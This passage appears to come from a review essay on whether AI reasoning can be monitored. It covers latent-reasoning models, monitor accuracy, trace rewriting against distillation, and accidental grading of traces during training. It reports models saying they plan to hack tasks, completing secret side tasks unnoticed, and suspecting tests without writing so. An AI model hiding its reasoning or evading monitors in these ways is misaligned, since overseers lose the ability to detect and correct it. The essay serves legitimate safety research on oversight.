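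Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe this evidence as correlational. They also developed a stricter test that doesn't need a known solution. They guess which calculation a latent state represents, change a number in the question, and check whether the state changes to the new result. In the smaller Coconut model, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three changes had to work for each step, and for 67% when all three had to work. This shows that the latent states track the right quantities, but not that the answer depends on them. An earlier patching experiment on CODI, which they cite, did show that the model's answers depend on the intermediate results stored in its latent states.

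Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found where this fails. They trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Given the inputs 3, 7 and 4, it should compute 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39.

On problems this short, the intermediate result was readable in all six latent states. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and patched in activations from the original problem. Patching at the marker that starts the latent reasoning restored every answer. Patching the first latent state restored about 80%, and patching the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Patching later states restored none, although the intermediate result was still readable there. A readable result may therefore be a copy the model no longer uses.

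With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, even in problems with 31 steps. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no intermediate results were readable in the long problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Their explanation is that with a modulus of 50, the model can often do well by using mainly the last few inputs. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about earlier steps is lost. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses at least some information. The chance that the last three inputs include at least one of these is 1 − (20/49)³, or about 93%. With a modulus of 41, no input loses any information, so the model has to account for every step.

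When researchers can't find a step in the latent states, their tools may have missed it, or the model may have skipped it. A correct answer to a 31-step problem doesn't show that the model carried out all 31 steps.

### Monitoring written and latent reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared four versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent states. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each latent state back into the corresponding written step.

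Some prompts included a user's correct guess at the answer. The monitor had to detect whether the guess had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model would have answered otherwise. The existing latent models for mathematics didn't benefit from such guesses, so Ferreira and colleagues first trained all four versions to rely on them to varying degrees.

They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case where the guess changed the answer than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The text monitor is a language model trained on labelled examples. It reads the question, the answer and any written steps, or the projected tokens for the latent models. The probe reads activations at the answer. These are approximate averages:

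| Model | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Everyday knowledge, text monitor | Everyday knowledge, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Written steps | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Written steps helped in mathematics because they often contradicted the model's final answer. In one trace, the model worked out 80 and then answered 60. When the guess had changed the answer, 79% of traces ended in such a mismatch, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible support for whichever option it chose, so only 26% of traces ended in a mismatch when the guess had changed the answer, compared with 7% otherwise. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help there either, because it produced the same empty pattern, beginning with "People", for every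 latent state.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to activations than on whether the model writes out its reasoning. In their test, the model that answered directly, without written reasoning, was about as easy to monitor as the others. The monitors evidently didn't need the reasoning for this target, so the test can't show how much an inspector loses when only the reasoning would reveal the target.

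Written steps were also easier to monitor. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with no special training scored about 0.88 on the written mathematics traces, while the probes and the other language-model monitors all needed labelled examples of the behaviour. Those monitors can also fail on unfamiliar questions. On a new set of everyday questions, the probe's score fell to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53 for SIM-CoT, barely better than guessing.

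### From small models to large ones

Stepwise internalisation was less successful on school mathematics than on multiplication. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after Deng and colleagues had removed them, and 38% when trained on answers alone. Phi-3 3.8B scored 74%, 31% and 28%, so it kept almost none of the benefit of written steps. The steps had a median length of only 24 tokens in the test set, while R1's mathematics traces averaged 3,456 in Roytburg and colleagues' study. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the training data, so a trace of R1's average length would take 432 passes. Removing 16 tokens per pass made training fail even on seven-digit multiplication.

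Larger models have more layers and may be able to internalise more reasoning, as Deng and colleagues expect. But depth grows slowly with size, so the added size should help most with reasoning that can run in parallel or has a shortcut. Internalising nine-digit multiplication does not show that a large model could work through a difficult proof without a written trace.

The encouraging results on reading latent states have a similar limitation. Coconut and CODI learn from short written solutions, which probably keeps their latent states close to language. The forum post *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* offers some support for this, since small decoders read CODI's latent states better when trained on ordinary text than when trained on the latent states themselves. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models less tied to natural language,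 such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether latent states would still reveal the influence of a hint after reinforcement learning.

Another forum post, *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, argues that latent reasoning will be easier to interpret than text in very large models, because it packs a whole thought into one position and because written traces will stop being reliable anyway. Carmen's puzzles fit the first reason, but each thought in them is a single multiplication or addition, and the researchers knew which numbers to expect. A better test would use a model that can solve problems in its latent states that it can't solve in writing, and none of these studies had one.

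## What developers report and what they let others see

Most of the experiments so far required access to the model's weights, its complete traces, or both. The developer of a closed model decides how much of a trace anyone else can read, and has a strong commercial reason to show little.

### Why a raw trace is worth hiding

A competitor who collects a model's raw traces can train a student on them and skip much of the expensive reinforcement learning. R1's students learned from 800,000 samples, but Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that tens of thousands can be enough. They say commercial developers usually withhold the trace or replace it with a short summary.

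OpenAI published only a few of o1's raw traces. Anthropic shows users automatic summaries of its models' reasoning, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read the whole trace. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are also open-weight, so access can differ between models from the same company.

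In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists the extraction of reasoning traces among the companies' more advanced tactics.

The accusation matters for research on R1, because the agencies say DeepSeek used American models to help train it. In its report, DeepSeek mentions only web pages in the pretraining data that contained answers by OpenAI models. If the agencies are right, more of R1's habits may come from other models than the published training recipe suggests. However, most of the models the agencies list for DeepSeek, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they can't have influenced the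 original version.

The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. This could mislead honest researchers. For example, someone testing faithfulness may send a model thousands of nearly identical questions, with and without a hint, and the developer could mistake this for distillation. If the developer then altered the responses, the researcher would unknowingly be measuring the effects of the defence instead of the model's usual behaviour.

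### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Ding and colleagues propose a compromise called PART, which makes two changes to a trace so that people can still follow it but student models learn less from it.

It first removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait". Students find these words hard to predict, and training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. For a single token, the strength of the training signal is

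Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p

Here p is the probability the student gives the teacher's token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the student is choosing between two tokens. If it gives the teacher's token 90%, the signal is 0.81 + 0.01 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.02. If it gives that token only 10%, the signal is 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.62, which is 81 times as strong.

PART then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. For example, a trace might read "Hmm, 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, then 10 + 7 = 17, so the first four primes add up to 17". PART would rewrite this as "The first four primes add up to 17, since 2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 7 = 17". People are used to this order from mathematics, where a lemma comes before its proof. But a student model that learns to write this way must produce 17 before it has written any of the sums.

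A small Qwen model can do the rewriting, at a cost of about 4% more computation. Ding and colleagues trained students on original and rewritten traces and averaged their scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science:

| Student | Number of traces | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 17,000 | 49.9% | 42.3% |
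| Qwen2.5 14B | 17,000 | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17,000 | 69.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 114,000 | 56.1% | 43.6% |

The 7-billion-parameter student did worse with 114,000 rewritten traces than with 17,000 original ones, so a competitor can't easily make up for the rewriting by collecting more data. But the 32-billion-parameter student lost only about 6 points, so rewriting makes distillation less effective without preventing it. These scores reflect both changes together, so they don't show whether removing the self-talk or changing the order reduced performance more.

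Ding and colleagues surveyed 31 people to find out whether the rewritten traces still inform readers. Each person compared four pairs of traces. Most found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred them to summaries. As in Bhambri's study, the questions measured people's impressions, not whether they could find a mistake.

### What a rewritten trace can no longer show

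A rewritten trace doesn't show when the model reached a result. In the example with the primes, the model may have worked out the sum or guessed 17 and justified it afterwards, and the two cases look the same after rewriting. Rewriting also removes the hesitation, even though Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking in R1 appeared mostly when the model's belief about the answer was really changing.

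Rewriting may also obscure statements of intent. OpenAI has reported that reasoning models often say openly that they plan to subvert a task, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". PART instructs its rewriter to avoid "I", "we" and "let's", so the rewriter might turn such a plan into a neutral remark that the test has a weakness.

Outsiders also can't use a rewritten trace to test whether the original trace drives the answer, because that test requires cutting or editing the text the model itself read while working. Nor can they measure the original's transfer utility by having a weaker model continue from the rewritten version. These problems are worse with summaries, which leave out most of the steps.

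### Graders that saw the traces

If a grader can see the trace, training may reward a model for not mentioning bad behaviour rather than for avoiding it. Developers therefore try to hide traces from their graders, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their graders had sometimes been able to see them.

Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed traces to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to rate the quality of responses. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

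Distillation may have had a similar effect more slowly. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves imitated still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A distilled model can therefore inherit the effect of a reward that its own training never used.

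The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases, one with Opus 4 and a much smaller one with Opus 4.6. One commenter argued that the 8% was harmless because a program that checks whether a task is complete doesn't need the trace. Another replied that a learned judge could easily penalize a model for writing that it intends to cheat.

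Later Claude models provide weak evidence on this. Another commenter, citing Anthropic's system card, says the share of affected episodes was 7.8% for Opus 4.7 and much lower for Opus 4.8. The reduction did not significantly change how often the model completed a secret task without a monitor noticing. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and if Opus 4.8 learned from older transcripts, it could have inherited the effect anyway.

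OpenAI found its own cases of accidental chain-of-thought grading after it built a system to detect them and scanned its past training runs. The affected models it had released included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which a grader with access to reasoning traces had scored about 1.5% of the training attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's account and assessed it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

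OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Access to the traces had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found no effect on monitorability. It then ran experiments in which it graded traces on purpose. All but one used more graded samples than any released model had received, and the trace properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

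Redwood mostly agreed but pointed out that these tests could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader penalizes only those attempts. The penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability stayed the same. Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to hide something like this.

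*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that grading only the output can also make traces less informative, partly because a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its traces look safe too. Redwood thinks this effect, or imitation of earlier models, could well matter more than the accidental grading of traces.

### How far outsiders can check these reports

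Companies gain little by inventing embarrassing mistakes, so the disclosures are easy to believe. The claim that the mistakes did no harm requires more trust. Redwood found OpenAI's account reasonable if readers give the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if they suspect it of cherry-picking evidence. The missing information includes the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret. Without it, outsiders can't work out whether a very weak pressure on the traces had a significant cumulative effect over training.

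Informed outsiders can also be wrong about what happened in training. The post about Anthropic's errors praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, and reported secondhand that people at OpenAI were working hard on this. OpenAI later disclosed that its traces had not been kept free of it.

The post suggests looking at 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance of finding at least one exposed trace is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. An outside auditor could run this check without knowing how the rest of the training worked, but would need the company's permission.

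### What developers say about their newest models

OpenAI's statements have become less optimistic. In a post about whether models can control their traces, OpenAI called the models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" but warned that this might change. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

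Wang and colleagues studied two abilities that could make a trace less useful. The first, solving problems without a trace, improved as base models got better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The second, controlling what the trace contains, could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by models, the two kinds of training that produce reasoning models. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning may still write it out.

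OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including tests of whether the model can evade a monitor and an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, by contrast, monitorability hardly changed over most of two large reinforcement learning runs. The decline from Sol to Astra could come from a better base model, a new architecture or different training, and outsiders can't separate these causes without the intermediate versions.

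In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic is more cautious about traces in general. It has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. But it does make a weaker claim, similar to the depth argument, that if the trace doesn't mention a topic, the model probably isn't working through a long chain of steps about it.

Anthropic supports this with a paraphrasing test much like the one Demski wanted. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems didn't make its answers worse, so the model apparently wasn't relying on a private code for those problems. The test doesn't cover other tasks, and it can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down. In a separate test, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of runs with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

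Some thoughts don't appear in the text. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools on transcripts from behavioural tests and found signs in about 29% of them that Mythos Preview suspected a test without writing so in its trace. Suspecting a test may take very few steps, so this is compatible with Anthropic's weaker claim.

### Translating activations into text

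On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). For years, its main aim had been to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into parts. That had proved difficult, and the team had become more worried that models would do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the trace.

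Translating activations into ordinary language has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so a description scores well only if it contains information about the activation.

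This reward doesn't require the description to be true or understandable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, as Demski feared for reasoning traces. But the descriptions read as plausible explanations, and in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

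Lindsey says that such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Outsiders can't check those monitors on Claude, whose activations are private, but they can test the method itself because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for several popular open models.
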